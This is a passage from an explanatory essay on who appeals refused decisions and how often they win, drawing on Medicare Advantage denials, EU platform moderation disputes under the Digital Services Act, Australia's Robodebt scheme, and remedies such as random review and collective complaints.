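| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |

Patients won nearly all their appeals over skilled nursing but only about a third of those over long-term hospitals. But they appealed a smaller share of the skilled nursing refusals, so the share of all refusals that insurers reversed was similar, at 17% for skilled nursing and 13% for long-term hospitals.

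According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, handled half of all requests for skilled nursing. When patients appealed its refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them. The figures don't show whether nH Predict played any part in those refusals.

KFF suggests two explanations for the 95%. Insurers may routinely refuse care that patients need, or they may find it cheaper to grant appeals than to contest them. If an insurer upholds a refusal and the independent reviewer disagrees, this counts against the insurer's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals can avoid this risk by granting almost all of them and still save money on patients who don't appeal.

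Whether an appeal succeeds depends partly on the insurer's policy. The American Hospital Association notes that success rates for appeals over inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. Differences in case strength alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

### Winning against a platform

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people the right to challenge social media platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body.

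Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). When it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But in 72% of all cases the platform did not send the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. If default decisions count as wins, users won 88% of cases, but the centre makes those decisions without assessing whether the platform was right.

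Even the 59% depends on what people complain about. The centre sided with users in 35% of the account suspensions it could examine, 52% of the disputes over removed posts and 63% of those over posts left up. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions, but platforms sent enough material for it to examine fewer than 150. If they sent enough for more of these cases, the overall success rate might well fall even if platforms' decisions were no more accurate.

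The platforms don't have to follow these decisions. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report on User Rights, a similar body in Berlin where two of them work. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in around 13%. Counting every decision against a platform as a corrected error would therefore include cases where the platform didn't follow the decision.

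### Who never appeals?

In a 1980–81 article, the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described how a harm becomes a dispute. People have to recognise that they have been harmed, blame somebody for it and then ask for a remedy, and some drop out at each stage.

Some people don't know that they can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe believes that whether people know about this right depends partly on how prominently platforms mention it. In its *Transparency Report* (2025), the centre asks national regulators to explain the option on their websites and through their helplines. Other people take their case to a body that can't hear it. Of the 8,749 cases User Rights received, it rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside the law's scope.

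People may decide against an appeal even when it is free. One insurer in the 2019 sample refused a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome a walking frame worth about $112, because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. A family might reasonably buy the frame instead of appealing. For a patient waiting in hospital, delay is the larger deterrent. A refusal delayed care by five or six days on average, and many patients have to pay towards each extra day in hospital.

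Fear is harder to measure. Someone on benefits may worry that an appeal will make officials look for faults in the rest of their claim. People who depend on the organisation they want to challenge may feel safer in a group, as the Uber drivers perhaps did when they complained through a human rights association.

Finally, many people have nobody to help them. Medicare Advantage patients should be better off than most because their doctors can appeal for them, yet nearly nine in ten refusals go unchallenged. In 2024, the share of refusals appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before a refusal, or may be less willing to challenge one. Patients' determination can't be the only reason for such a large difference.

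### How Robodebt survived its defeats

Australia's Robodebt scheme kept running for years while people won appeals against it. It calculated debts by spreading a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, the scheme would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight. She would seem to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits.

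On 8 March 2017 the law professor Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the Robodebt scheme was unlawful. A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* said that the tribunal had objected to income averaging in at least 424 cases. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that about 433,000 people had unlawful debts, roughly a thousand times the number of those cases.

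The department running the scheme could have appealed Carney's decisions or changed its method, but it did neither. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the case and any findings about the scheme would have become public. By accepting defeat in each case, the department avoided this publicity and continued averaging other people's incomes.

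The manager of the department's appeals branch later told the royal commission that she had not read the key 2017 ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 per person, and the staff had other work, but someone needed to notice when the tribunal called the whole method unlawful.

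The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them meant to stop officials from ignoring such rulings. In March 2026, the Australian MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated government decisions (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

### Reaching people who don't appeal

Representatives, such as doctors, lawyers or free advice services, can help with almost every barrier. They know the deadline, can judge whether a case is worth pursuing and may be less afraid of the organisation. But people have to find a representative first, and those who have already given up probably won't look. More representatives would lead to more appeals, but the appealed cases still wouldn't be typical of all refusals.

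A collective complaint can help people who never come forward. In 2019 the Australian government conceded that one woman's debt under Robodebt was unlawful, in a test case she brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid. A separate class action led to the 2021 settlement, which also covered people who had never appealed. Under the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and EU countries may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. But these organisations choose which problems to pursue, and a large case can take years. Collective action also works better for a shared fault, such as Robodebt's income averaging, than for a mistake about one person's medical history.

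Random review doesn't depend on anyone complaining. If an insurer had independent doctors examine a simple random sample of 1,000 refusals, it could measure an error rate of 13% to within about two percentage points. It would need a sample of about the same size whether it had refused fifty thousand requests or four million. The sample could include extra cases from groups that face many refusals. For example, insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else.

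A sample on its own corrects only the errors in it, so its main value is in showing where to look for more. When the inspector general asked for files on payments that insurers had refused, one insurer discovered that its software had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider. The insurer paid the $108 claim and, without needing anyone to appeal, found and reported 163 other payments that the same fault might have affected.

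A duty to correct like cases would require the organisation to search for them whenever an appeal or a sample exposed an error. Software makes the search easier because an agency can usually list every decision that used a particular rule. Deciding which cases are alike may still take judgement. The woman with back pay and another claimant with a sudden bonus might look identical in the data, although the rules treat them differently.

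An agency that thinks a tribunal got the law wrong should be able to appeal within a fixed time. If it doesn't appeal, it should have to apply the ruling to everyone affected. Under this rule, Australia's government would have had to defend averaging in public in 2017 or stop using it.

Of these remedies, random review combined with a duty to correct similar cases would do the most for people who never appeal. Representatives are still needed for errors that occur only once, because even a large sample will miss most of them.

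### If everyone appealed

A chatbot can draft an appeal in seconds, which removes much of the effort that now deters people. It could also overwhelm reviewers with long letters, some citing rules that don't exist. Appeals Centre Europe had nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but AI may not be the reason, because during that year the centre began to cover Instagram and account suspensions, and user groups sent in many disputes.

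A backlog grows whenever appeals arrive faster than reviewers can decide them. If 120 arrive each working day and the staff can decide 100, they will be 1,000 behind after 50 days, and a new appeal will wait two weeks. A manager might then cut the time for each case until nobody reads the evidence, or let software decide the appeals. Charging a fee would reduce the number of appeals, but it would deter poor people with good cases before it deterred a company that sends appeals in bulk.

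Extra appeals may cost less than organisations fear. If AI tripled the number of Medicare Advantage appeals to about 1.4 million a year, and each took half an hour, insurers would need roughly 280 more full-time reviewers for a programme with 33 million members. Complicated medical cases would take longer, but even several times as many reviewers would be a modest expense for insurers of this size. Handling extra appeals would be harder for platforms that already have 165 million.

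Reviewers could also group appeals. If 10,000 people object to the same calculation, a senior reviewer can settle the question once for all of them. A short form with fields for the error and the document that proves it would make a padded letter less useful. Urgent cases, such as that of a patient waiting to leave hospital, could go first. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms bear the cost of out-of-court disputes, so they can save money by making fewer mistakes or admitting them early. At User Rights, platforms corrected their decision before a ruling in 35.8% of completed cases.

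Making appeals easier could also lower their success rate. If people appealed 34.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals instead of 11.5%, more of the appeals would be weak, and the success rate might drop from 80.7% to, say, 60%. Insurers would still reverse 20.7% of their refusals instead of 9.3%, so more than twice as many patients would get their treatment, even though an insurer could cite the lower success rate as proof that people were appealing for no good reason.
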